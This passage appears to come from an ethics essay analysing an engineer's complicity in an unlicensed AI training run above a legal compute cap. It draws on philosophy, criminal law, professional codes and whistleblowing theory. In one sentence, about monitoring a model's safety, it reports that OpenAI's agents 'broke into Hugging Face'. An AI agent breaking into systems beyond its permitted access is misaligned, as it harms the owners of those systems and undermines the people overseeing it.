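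| | Mara before day 60 | Mara after day 60, if she stays | Procurement manager | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the breach | No | Yes | Yes, from the start | No |
| Could refuse | She had no reason to | Yes, at the cost of her job | Yes | Had no reason to |
| Contribution | Large: she built the pipeline | Large: she keeps it working | Large: the run needed the chips | Negligible |
| Shared the founder's purpose | Only in wanting a licensed run to succeed | Perhaps not at all | Yes, at least in hiding the purchase | No |
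| Blame | None, unless she ignored warning signs | Considerable, and growing | The most of the three | None |

Mara deserves no blame for building the pipeline if she had no reason to doubt the licence, even though it may be her biggest contribution to the run. If the founder had refused to let any engineer see the licence, or had told her never to mention the run's size to visitors, she should have asked why. Not asking would be wilful ignorance, which Stanbury and colleagues distinguish from the ignorance of someone whose employer has hidden the facts from her.

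The procurement manager is a principal in deceiving the supplier because he carried out the deception himself. He is an accomplice in the training run, much like someone who helps plan a robbery but stays home on the day.

Suppose the cleaner overhears the truth. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of the 2013 book, mentions the book's examples of a postman who delivered death sentences and other Nazi mail, and of Osama bin Laden's driver. Their jobs were also ordinary, but the postman carried the orders and the driver took bin Laden where he wanted to go. Cleaning contributes almost nothing to a training run. Gardner thinks preventing wrongs is everyone's concern, and failing to prevent one can sometimes amount to complicity, but people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs. The cleaner may have a reason to tell someone, but does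 not share in the wrong by emptying the bins.

B is the same in every column, and it depends on how dangerous the run is. If the model could harm strangers, keeping it going is serious. If it is as harmless as the founder believes, the only wrongs left are the deception and the unfair advantage over companies that obeyed the cap, and Mara's share of the blame is smaller.

A complicit person has to justify her part in the wrong, and she may be able to. Stanbury and colleagues, writing about doctors whose fertility clinics push unproven treatments, think that such a person owes more than a token moral response. She might challenge the practice or reduce her own part in it. Mara would not meet this standard by sending the founder one worried message and going back to work.

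### "Someone else would do it"

Mara's most tempting excuse is that the founder would replace her with another engineer and the run would finish anyway. This excuse is about who keeps this run going, while the founder's race argument was about whether a rival would build such a model.

*Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, from God and the Good Life, retells a well-known example that Williams invented in 1973. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will probably push the research harder. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, seems bound to tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be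 developed more slowly.

Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of the commitments he lives by, but a utilitarian would weigh it as just one more feeling. This explains why George may refuse the job without being squeamish. It does not show that he must refuse whatever the consequences. If taking the job would prevent thousands of deaths, most people would want him to take it.

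Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist answer in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It." As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, Glover accepts that an otherwise wrong act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference. But he thinks people claim this far too easily. In his example, 100 villagers have 100 beans each for lunch, and 100 bandits each take one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, yet all of them go hungry. Glover says each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm, which is one whole lunch. Similarly, an engineer whose contribution to a training run is too small to notice has still done her fraction of any harm it causes.

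He also describes spirals, in which a small act has larger effects because other people respond to it. Mara's resignation might lead a colleague to ask why she left, and then to leave too. The founder would have to find a replacement and either deceive them, putting them in the position Mara was in before day 60, or tell them the truth and create another possible witness.

Now suppose her departure would delay the run by two weeks while a replacement learned the pipeline. Two weeks of training is about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the legal limit. The run would finish around day 185 instead of day 171, giving the regulator more time to discover it. If there is a 1% chance of discovery each day, the chance that the regulator finds the run before it ends rises from about 67% (1 − 0.99^111) to a little over 71% (1 − 0.99^125).

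A gain of four percentage points is small, but it would matter if the model were dangerous, and it disproves the claim that she makes no difference. The delay also shows that her contribution is fairly central, though not irreplaceable. The same two weeks would also postpone the project's benefits, so the calculation counts against staying only if the run does more harm than good. On Kutz's view, however, she is complicit even if her leaving would barely delay the run.

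Gardner seems to have the best test of the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway. An arms dealer can use it to justify his sales only if he made them in order to prevent other dealers' sales. George could pass this test if he took the job to keep out the keener chemist and worked slowly. Mara can't pass if she stays for the salary and thinks of her replacement only afterwards.

### Following orders at Volkswagen

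James Liang, a diesel engineer, had worked for Volkswagen since 1983. In 2006 he and his colleagues began designing a new diesel engine for the American market and realised that it could not both satisfy customers and meet the limits on nitrogen oxides. They used software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Liang moved to California in 2008 to help launch the cars, and the deception continued until 2015.

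He pleaded guilty in September 2016 to one count of conspiracy to commit fraud and violate the Clean Air Act, and cooperated with prosecutors. His lawyer said he had been too loyal to his employer and asked for home detention. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison. In August 2017 Judge Sean Cox sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000, ten times the fine prosecutors had sought.

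Orders can reduce an employee's blame if they come with a threat so severe that refusal is not a real choice, or if the employee reasonably trusts that a superior has checked the law. Neither excuse helps someone in Liang's position much. He was an experienced engineer who understood what the software was for, and refusing would have risked his career, which is serious but far less coercive than a gun to a bank teller's head. Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's American environmental office and lied to regulators, received seven years in prison, but the managers' greater responsibility did not cancel Liang's.

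Mara is less to blame than Liang because she did not help design the deception. Before day 60 she could reasonably rely on the founder's word about the licence. After that, an instruction to keep the data flowing is no new evidence about whether the run is lawful. If losing the job would also mean losing her visa or her family's health insurance, she would be less free to refuse and somewhat less to blame, but she would still be choosing to help.

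### Staying to make the project safer

Mara could have a better reason to stay than her salary. Because she controls the data, she might remove detailed instructions for growing dangerous pathogens before the model is trained on them, which an indifferent replacement might not do.

Whether this reduces expected harm depends on what she would otherwise do. Assume that the run is certain to finish if she stays, and that it would finish with probability q if she took her best alternative. If her safety work removes a share s of the danger, staying lowers the expected harm only if

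s > 1 − q.

Suppose the run has a 90% chance of finishing if she resigns quietly. Her filtering then has to remove more than 10% of the danger, which seems possible. But if telling the regulator has an 80% chance of stopping the run, q is only 20%, and she would have to remove more than 80% of the danger. The argument for staying can look strong just because she has compared staying only with resigning quietly.

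She must also be able to carry out the safety work. If the founder can overrule her filter to meet a deadline, s may be close to zero. She also needs a way to find out whether the filter works, which is difficult in a project that can't ask outsiders to test the model. Even OpenAI missed the early warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Aid organisations have faced a harsher version of this choice. In 1994, men who had carried out the genocide in Rwanda controlled refugee camps across the border and diverted aid to rebuild their forces. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières decided that November to withdraw. Other sections stayed into 1995, caring for sick refugees who needed them and hoping to improve matters. Lepora and Goodin discuss the camps in their book, and *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains their general view that contributing to a wrong can be the lesser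 evil, but that people who choose it should admit it is an evil instead of using their good intentions as an excuse. Admitting this helps even someone who is right to stay, because it reminds her to keep looking for a way out.

Mara's reasons for staying have become rationalisations if they never change what she does. She might be doing exactly the job she did on day 59 and now calling it safety work. Or she might decide, each time the founder refuses a precaution, that she is needed even more. She could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her leave. If she decides on day 60 that the filter must be in place by day 67, and she is still waiting for it on day 90, she is rationalising.

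Some kinds of help also do more for safety than others. Filtering pathogen data makes the model less dangerous, while repairing the pipeline so that training can resume mainly makes the model arrive sooner. If she has to do a lot of repair work to be allowed to do a little filtering, the arrangement helps the founder more than it helps safety.

### What the criminal law asks

Mara's country is invented, so nobody can say exactly what crimes she might commit there. But if exceeding the cap is a crime, American and English law give an idea of how a court would approach her case.

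A person **aids and abets** a crime by helping or encouraging somebody else to commit it. Almost any act can count as help, so liability depends largely on the helper's state of mind. Kutz explains that under the dominant rule in the United States, she must intend to assist the crime, and knowing that her acts will help isn't enough. But a jury can infer intention from what she does once she knows. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), which arose from a drug deal that ended in gunfire, the Supreme Court held that someone who actively takes part in a crime with full knowledge of it intends to assist it. But the defendant must have learned about the gun early enough to walk away.

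By that reasoning, Mara risks sharing in the wrong only after day 60. She has 111 days to leave the project, and every repair she makes to the pipeline is evidence that she has decided to stay.

English judges once held that someone who helped with a crime was an accomplice if they knew their acts would help. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court required an intention to assist or encourage the crime, and treated foresight of the crime as evidence of that intention. *Beyond the Present-Fault Paradigm* describes the law on an accomplice's state of mind as still uncertain.

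**Conspiracy** is an agreement to commit a crime. American federal law usually also requires one of the conspirators to take a step towards carrying it out. The agreement can be unspoken, so Mara might join one on day 61 by helping the founder hide the run from an auditor. A conspirator can then be guilty of foreseeable crimes that the others commit to further the plan. In *Smith v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court put the burden of proving withdrawal from a conspiracy on the defendant and said that merely ceasing to take part is not enough.

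People who supply ordinary goods usually face less legal risk. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that sellers of sugar and yeast did not join a bootlegging conspiracy merely by knowing that their customers were distilling illegally. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had kept selling a country doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. The cleaner is more like the sugar seller, while an engineer who tailors a pipeline to one unlawful run is closer to the drug company, but only once she knows the run is unlawful.

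**Wilful blindness** prevents people from escaping liability by taking care not to find out. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court required two things: the defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must deliberately avoid learning of it. If Mara strongly suspected on day 50 that there was no licence and asked a colleague to keep the regulator's letters away from her, a court could treat her as if she had known. If the thought simply never occurred to her, it could not. (The export-control rules on knowledge are a separate risk for anyone who works with smuggled chips.)

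Good-faith work gets different treatment because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind at the time of the act, so Mara can't become guilty on day 60 for having built a pipeline in good faith months earlier. But an act that began innocently can continue after the person learns the truth. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, then refused to move it, and was guilty of assault. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering and went to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had done nothing about a danger he had created. Neither case was about complicity, and a court might not extend them to an engineer who resigns and leaves her software running. The comparison is still fair morally, because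 Mara has more reason than a stranger to do something about a pipeline she built.

### When guilt and blame differ

Lepora and Goodin allow for many degrees of complicity, whereas the law often starts with only two categories. An English statute of 1861, which Kaiserman (2021) quotes in *Against Accomplice Liability*, makes anyone who aids a serious crime liable to punishment "as a principal offender", and American federal law has a similar rule. Judges can take account of a smaller role at sentencing. Kaiserman would abandon accomplice liability altogether. Kutz, in *Complicity*, also thinks criminal law misunderstands how members of a group are related to what the group does.

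Mara could be legally guilty but hardly to blame. If the cap were an absurd rule that officials used to harass their critics, helping to exceed it would still be a crime, but the wrong she contributed to might be slight or non-existent. She could also be to blame without being guilty of anything. Many legal systems impose no general duty to report a crime, so an engineer who stops working on the run and keeps quiet may face no risk of prosecution. Stanbury and colleagues would call this acquiescence and think it can still leave her with a responsibility to act. Carelessness can also make an engineer blameworthy without making her guilty. If she should have noticed the missing licence but didn't, she has not been wilfully blind, but strangers whom the model endangers could reasonably complain that she never looked.

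A real person in Mara's position needs her own lawyer, preferably before she confronts the founder, copies documents or signs a statement. The company's lawyers represent the company and may have to pass on what she tells them. She should not delete anything, because destroying evidence can be a crime even if her earlier work was innocent. She also needs advice quickly, because on day 60 she can still say she has only just found out, and that becomes harder to say with each day she keeps the data flowing.

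## Refusing to take part, and the limits of duty to an employer

If Mara tells the founder on day 60 that she wants to stop, the founder can point out that she signed a contract agreeing to do her job well, act in the company's interests and keep its secrets. Most engineers are right to take such promises seriously, even when they dislike a project. But these promises have limits, and Mara has probably reached them.

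### What an engineer owes an employer

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American organization, tells engineers to act for each employer as "faithful agents or trustees". A faithful agent works competently, does not help her employer's rivals and follows reasonable instructions, including some she disagrees with. An engineer who thinks the company has picked a poor way to clean its training text should say so. If the founder still prefers that method, the engineer should usually use it, because a company could get very little done if its staff reopened every decision.

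Whether employees owe a company loyalty is more controversial. The philosopher Ronald Duska argued in 1985 that they cannot. He thought loyalty involves making sacrifices without expecting a reward, as people do for their families, whereas a company hires people to make money and lets them go when it no longer needs them. His argument seems too sweeping for a small laboratory whose staff joined because they believed in its work. But even if Mara owes the company loyalty, she does not owe it to the founder personally. The founder has exposed the company and everyone who works there to prosecution without telling them, so an engineer who cared about the company would want the run to stop.

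An engineer's duties to her employer come from her agreement to help, and promising to do something wrong does not make it right. If a man promises to help a friend burgle a house, the promise creates no duty for him to weigh against the harm to the householder. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of court decisions, similarly says that agents must follow their principal's *lawful* instructions. After day 60 the founder has no claim on Mara's work on this run.

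An engineer's duties to an employer depend on whether the purpose of the work is morally tolerable, not just on whether the work is lawful. The chemical-weapons laboratory in Bernard Williams's example was lawful, but George could still have had good reason to refuse to work there. A nurse who promised to keep quiet about doctors secretly treating a persecuted minority should probably keep that promise, even though the doctors are breaking the law. The standard for calling a purpose intolerable has to be high, because employers could not rely on their engineers if any serious disagreement cancelled the engineers' duties.

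The duty of confidentiality also has exceptions. ACM (2018), the computing society, asks professionals to protect secrets unless they are evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the society's own code. Professionals should disclose such evidence only to appropriate authorities. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society, requires engineers to keep confidences only where doing so is consistent with the law and the public interest. An English judge took a similar view in *Gartside v Outram* (1856), in which a firm of wool brokers wanted to stop a former clerk from using what he had learned there. The clerk alleged that the firm had cheated its customers, and the judge said that no one could be made "the confidant of a crime or a fraud".

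So Mara does not have to keep the missing licence secret from the regulator. But the founder's lawbreaking does not entitle her to sell the company's training methods to a competitor or post them online, and if the model is dangerous, publishing them could make matters worse.

### Could a code of ethics excuse the founder?

The founder might defend the run by citing the professional codes, because two of them allow an engineer to break the law in some circumstances. The IEEE and NSPE codes contain no such exception.

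| Code | What it asks | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| ACM, principle 2.3 | Abide by existing rules, including laws and an employer's policies | A "compelling ethical justification" |
| ACM/IEEE-CS, clause 6.06 | Obey all laws governing the work | "Exceptional circumstances" in which obeying is inconsistent with the public interest |
| IEEE | Avoid unlawful conduct in professional activities | None stated |
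| NSPE, canon I.6 | Behave lawfully, as well as honourably and ethically | None stated |

Under the ACM code, a rule may be unethical if it has an inadequate moral basis or causes recognisable harm. The founder could argue that a cap set too low causes harm by delaying useful research. But ACM also expects anyone who breaks a rule to consider existing channels first and to accept responsibility. The founder applied for a licence only once and did not appeal. It is also hard to see how the founder can accept responsibility while hiding the research from everyone who might hold them responsible.

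Clause 6.06 looks more promising for the founder because it does not mention existing channels. However, ACM/IEEE-CS also ask engineers to consider how a reasonably well-informed public would view their decisions, and the founder has kept the public uninformed. Other clauses forbid deception about software, improper financial practices, and the use of unlawfully obtained data. The code also forbids managers to ask a software engineer to do anything inconsistent with it, so the founder breaches it again by asking Mara to keep the pipeline going.

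A breach would be easier to defend under either of the more permissive codes if it were tiny and the founder had announced it in advance, after losing an appeal.

In *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics* (2018), Christoph Becker, a researcher at the University of Toronto, argues that the ACM code contradicts itself. Principle 1.2 tells professionals to avoid harm, but if they build a system that harms people intentionally, it requires them to ensure that the harm is "ethically justified". Becker objects that this permits intentional harm without requiring them to consider whether the good achieved outweighs it. He also argues that principle 1.2 is unethical by the standard of the code's own principle 2.3, because it lacks an adequate moral basis and causes harm that people could avoid by violating it.

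Becker was quoting a draft of principle 2.3. In the final version, ACM dropped the words about breaking a rule to mitigate harm and added the advice about existing channels. It had also changed principle 1.2 to require professionals to minimise all harm, which Becker welcomed but thought insufficient. The contradiction is probably less serious than he claims, because principle 1.2 does not order anyone to cause harm, so an engineer can follow both principles.

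Becker's other complaint is more damaging to the founder. He points out that scientists who experiment on people must get approval from an ethics board, because those who want to take a risk should not be the only judges of whether it is justified. The ACM principle on intentional harm does not require outside approval, and neither does principle 2.3 on breaking rules. A sincere but overconfident founder could read both principles carefully and conclude that the run was fine.

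These codes have little force over most AI researchers. NSPE (2026) describes its code as expressing what the profession demands of licensed engineers. American states license engineers mainly for work such as designing bridges and buildings, and few people who write software need a licence. The organisation that sets the licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam after April 2019, by which time only 81 people had taken it. ACM has a committee that rules on complaints, but it cannot expel a researcher who is not a member, and an expelled member can go on training models.

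The codes can still help someone in Mara's position. ACM says a professional's own ethical judgement should be "the final guide" in deciding whether to take on an assignment. She can quote this to the founder to show that her refusal is an ordinary part of professional life.

### From refusing a task to resigning in public

Conscientious refusal can be as small as refusing a single task. Suppose Mara says that she won't repair the pipeline when it breaks, but will carry on with her other duties. She keeps her salary, the founder learns that she objects, and she can still see what is happening. If the pipeline breaks every ten days and a colleague takes a day longer than she would to fix it, the remaining 111 days of training would include about 11 breakdowns, and the run would end around day 182 instead of day 171.

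Refusing a task works best when only that task is wrong, as when a manager at a lawful laboratory asks an engineer to falsify a safety test. Here the whole run is unlawful, so if Mara refuses to repair the pipeline but spends the time speeding up the chips, she may help the founder more than before.

She could refuse the whole project and ask for other work. She would then contribute nothing to the run but would still be at the company, where colleagues could ask why she moved. She might lose a promotion or the founder's trust. The company would also need to have other work for her, and a small company that has put $16 million of chips into one model may not. If there is a lawful product, her work on it could also help make the company look respectable to investors and auditors.

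If Mara resigns, she stops helping altogether. The company loses someone who knows the pipeline well, which could delay the run by a couple of weeks. But Mara loses much more, including her wages, any shares she has not yet earned, and perhaps her visa or health insurance. She also can no longer see what happens on the project, so she will not know if the founder removes a safety filter a week later.

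An employee who leaves normally owes her employer an orderly handover. Mara does not owe one for this run, because teaching a replacement to operate the pipeline would also contribute to the run. She can return her laptop and passwords and decline to train anyone.

Refusing to work usually deprives a project of something, but Mara's pipeline will keep feeding the model after she stops. If her job already lets her take it offline, stopping it and telling the founder immediately is close to refusing to operate it. The founder can restart it, but will have to decide to do so. Even an open shutdown could expose her to a legal claim, so she should ask her lawyer first. Secretly corrupting the data is sabotage. It would deceive colleagues who don't know the truth, and it might produce a model that behaves unpredictably instead of no model. The ACM code of ethics allows people to disrupt *malicious*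 systems without authorisation in exceptional circumstances and with extraordinary precautions, but a misguided founder's training run hardly qualifies.

If she resigns with a public statement, other people learn that something is wrong. Colleagues may leave too, and journalists may start asking questions. The effect depends on what she says. A statement that she has "lost confidence in the company's direction" gives a regulator nothing to investigate, and readers may take it for an ordinary quarrel. If she says that the company is running an unlicensed model above the legal limit, her statement is also a disclosure, and she needs to know beforehand whether the law protects her. The company may sue her over confidentiality, and other companies may hesitate to hire her.

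### The right to withdraw

UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which member states adopted in November 2017, addresses projects that undermine human welfare, dignity or human rights, or are "dual use", which usually means that they have both civilian and military applications. Under paragraph 16(a)(iii), researchers have "the right to withdraw from those projects if their conscience so dictates". The Recommendation also applies to technicians and support staff, so Mara would not have to show that she is a scientist.

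The same paragraph gives researchers "the right and responsibility" to speak freely about their concerns and to report them. UNESCO therefore treats withdrawal as a right, and speaking up as both a right and a responsibility.

Under the Recommendation, employers should protect researchers from retribution. But it is not a treaty, so Mara could not sue under it if the founder dismissed her for withdrawing. Paragraph 17 only asks governments to "urge" other employers, such as private companies, to follow it. Paragraph 16 also lets employers depart from these rights where they think it necessary, provided they specify the cases as explicitly and narrowly as possible.

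She might be able to sue under employment law. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason, but courts in many states make an exception for workers who refuse to break the law. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed a man to sue an oil company that he said had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. Texas has a narrower rule. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), a deckhand said his employer had fired him for refusing to pump dirty water from a boat illegally. The state's Supreme Court let him sue but required him to prove that he was fired solely for refusing to commit a crime. An employer in Texas can therefore defend itself by showing that it also had another reason, such as poor performance.

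Employees in England have a general right not to be unfairly dismissed, although as of December 2026 they normally need two years' service to use it. In *Morrish v Henlys* (1973), a driver refused to go along with a manager's falsified fuel records, and the court ruled that the company had dismissed him unfairly.

These rules give much weaker protection to people who object to lawful work. Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho, opposed developing a medicine for infants because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. Her managers took her off the project and she resigned. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), New Jersey's Supreme Court said that an employee could sue if her dismissal violated a clear mandate of public policy, and that a professional code of ethics could sometimes express such a policy. The court still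 ruled against Pierce. Testing on infants could not begin without the government's approval, so the judges saw the dispute as a disagreement between doctors about lawful research.

Mara's case would be stronger than Pierce's, because she can point to a statute and a number. Her legal position may also depend on how she leaves. Someone who resigns usually has to prove that her employer made her working conditions so bad that she had no real choice. If Mara refuses in writing to work on the run, gives the missing licence as her reason and waits for the founder to dismiss her, she can more easily show why she lost her job. She would also have to stop working on the run while she waits. A court can award her money, perhaps years later, but that may not restore a lost visa or career.

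### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build the weapon first. An extract from his memoir, *Rotblat Account*, describes a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 with his host, the British physicist James Chadwick. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally.

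According to recollections quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat was already unhappy about the work but stayed at first because he thought the Germans might still find a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he asked to go home.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick file that accused Rotblat of being a spy who planned to fly to Britain and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that agents had invented the conversations in the file. But he had broken a security rule by visiting someone in Santa Fe, though he went for harmless reasons and with Chadwick's permission. This small, unrelated breach made him vulnerable when he refused to take part, which is a good reason for anyone in his position to follow even minor rules carefully, such as those on expenses and passwords.

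The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat's resignation ended his own part in the bomb but had no detectable effect on whether it was built. The Americans tested the weapon less than seven months later and used it on two cities in August 1945. The order of silence also removed the main way a resignation can influence others, since his colleagues thought he was leaving out of worry for his wife and could hardly follow a moral example they didn't know he had set. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds after it became clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

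Rotblat talked with other scientists, before he left and long afterwards, about why those with doubts had stayed. Most often they were curious whether the bomb would work and felt they should join the debate about its use only after the test. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He adds that most of the scientists were not troubled at all and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

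Any of these people could be working beside Mara. The wish to see the result before objecting is particularly dangerous, because an engineer who waits until day 171 will be objecting to a finished model. Some scientists who stayed with the bomb project did object before the bomb was used. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures at the project's Chicago laboratory on a petition urging restraint. The petition never reached President Truman, so objecting from inside did not stop the bombing either.

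Rotblat moved into medical physics so that his work would benefit people. He helped to found a British association of atomic scientists and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the good and bad uses of nuclear energy. He and Bertrand Russell later helped to establish the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed disarmament. Rotblat and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Leaving the project may not have fulfilled his whole duty, but his work over the next 60 years surely did much to fulfil it.

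Rotblat did not explain in print why he had left until 40 years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). Wartime secrecy explains the first months of that silence but not the decades that followed. An earlier account might have helped scientists who were deciding whether to leave other weapons programmes. He was also modest about his example, writing that because he was not an absolute pacifist, he could not guarantee that he would behave differently if the same situation arose again.

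### A resignation from OpenAI

In February 2026 the economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI after two years, on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained in a *New York Times* essay that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that advertising would give OpenAI a growing incentive to exploit this information. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she suggested other ways to pay for the service.

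Hitzig's work and the advertisements were lawful, so she had no crime to report, and OpenAI had announced its plans publicly. If she had left without a word, it would be hard to say that she had wronged anyone. Her argument did not stop the tests, but it let readers weigh the view of someone who had seen the company from inside.

### Whether leaving is enough

Mara could argue that once she resigns, she has done all that anyone can demand of her. She took part innocently, stopped when she learned the truth and gave up her job. The founder is responsible for what happens next. Everyone has some reason to prevent serious harm, but people don't usually have to ruin themselves to do it, and she has already given up more than most bystanders will. She may also be wrong about the danger. If the model is harmless, going further than resigning could put 20 colleagues out of work for very little benefit.

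This argument is strong for someone who was only near a wrong, but Mara built the pipeline. The ACM Code of Ethics requires those responsible for well-intended work that causes unintended harm to undo or mitigate that harm as much as possible. Mara didn't intend to feed an unlawful model, but her software will keep feeding it after she leaves.

The economist Albert Hirschman made a related point in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A customer who dislikes a brand of toothpaste can switch to another and no longer be affected, but if a country's schools or foreign policy deteriorate, people who quit the responsible organisation still have to live with the results. That gives them a reason to keep arguing from outside. Mara can leave the company, but if the model turns out to be dangerous, she and everyone else will still be exposed to it.

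When an employer insists on plans that fall short of engineering standards, NSPE likewise requires engineers to notify the proper authorities as well as withdraw from the project. Applying such an absolute rule to every objection would be too harsh. How much a person owes after she leaves should depend on how serious the danger is, how sure she is of it, how much she contributed, how much speaking out would harm her, and who else could act.

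The last of these separates Mara from Rotblat. He left a project that two governments had authorised and were supervising. The responsible officials already knew about the bomb, so his silence hid nothing from them, though it did keep an argument from his colleagues. Telling the public in December 1944 would also have told the enemy. Mara's regulator refused the licence and does not know about the run. If she goes home and says nothing, it may not find out before the model is finished.

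## Reporting the project

If Mara reports the project on day 60, the regulator can order the founder to stop with about 65% of the computation left. But she would be accusing her employer of breaking the law, using information she has only because of her job, and prosecutors might investigate her own role. Philosophers disagree about when an insider may make such a report and when she must.

### De George's conditions

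The American philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions in 1981, in an article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes them in full. An engineer *may* go public about an unsafe product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has made her concerns known to her superiors; and
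3. having got no satisfaction from them, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

She *must* go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

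Another wording, in course material from TU Delft, covers harmful policies as well as products, so it fits a secret training run better. Conditions 2 and 3 let a company correct a mistake before anyone damages its reputation. Under conditions 4 and 5, nobody has to ruin her career for a purely symbolic act.

The logs from Mara's pipeline and the regulator's letter refusing the licence would together convince most people that the run is unlawful. Condition 1 is harder to establish because it depends on how dangerous the model is. If the model is as harmless as the founder believes, De George's conditions do not permit her to go public.

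But De George was writing about going public. A regulator can check a claim in confidence before acting, so Mara should need less justification for telling the regulator than for telling a newspaper. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) likewise treats reports to the media as raising more ethical questions than reports inside an organisation or to a supervisory authority.

### Davis's complicity theory

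Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that the standard theory, whose leading version is De George's, has too many exceptions to serve as a rule. If whistleblowing were a duty to rescue strangers, it should require fairly little sacrifice, since people are rarely morally obliged to ruin themselves to help others. Yet whistleblowers often lose their careers. Many reveal wrongs that injure nobody physically, and many fail to prevent anything.

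Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In January 1986 he argued against launching *Challenger*, and the shuttle broke up the next day, killing its crew of seven. Boisjoly then gave documents and testimony to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He could no longer save the crew, but most people think he was right to testify. A defender of De George could answer that Boisjoly was helping to prevent another accident.

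On Davis's own theory, a person must disclose what she knows when:

- she learned it through her work for an organisation;
- she belongs to the organisation voluntarily;
- she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong;
- she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she does not disclose it;
- she has good reason for both beliefs; and
- both beliefs are true.

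Mara's duty to report comes from her own part in the wrong. Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing* quotes Davis as writing that whistleblowers "are generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". Mara meets all the conditions if the founder's deception counts as seriously wrong. Resigning would not release her from the duty, because her pipeline would keep feeding the model.

### Where the two theories disagree about Mara

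| Situation | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks a report would probably fail | She may report but need not | She must report |
| Telling the founder first would let the founder destroy evidence | She should still try the internal channels first | She must report, and need not warn the founder |
| The model is harmless, but the founder lied about the licence | She has no grounds for going public | She must report if the lie is a serious wrong |
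| A cleaner, not Mara, learns the truth | The cleaner may have to report | The cleaner has no duty, having contributed almost nothing |

De George's demand for strong evidence of success seems too strict when the danger is very great. A 20% chance of stopping a run that could kill thousands of people is worth far more than a near-certainty of saving some investors' money. Davis's view has the opposite problem, because if the regulator ignores Mara's report, her pipeline will still be feeding the model, and it is not obvious how the report has ended her complicity. The best answer is probably that hiding the run is part of the wrong, and she would no longer be helping to hide it.

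Telling the founder first has real advantages. She might have misunderstood something, and a founder who agreed to stop could do so within the hour. Let a be the probability that the founder agrees, d the probability that a founder who refuses destroys enough evidence to defeat a later report, and s the probability that a report made without warning succeeds. Telling the founder first is the better way to stop the run only if

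a + (1 − a) × (1 − d) × s > s.

If s is 80% and d is 50%, the founder must be at least two-thirds likely to agree. If the founder would almost never destroy evidence, so that d is 10%, a chance of about 29% is enough. Mara knows that the founder has already used a front company and lied to her about the licence, so she has reason to think d is high and a is low. According to The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility*, De George thinks that whistleblowing is "not clearly justifiable" unless the employee has told her supervisor. That presumption is sensible at a large car company with several layers of honest managers, but a poor one when the supervisor committed the fraud.

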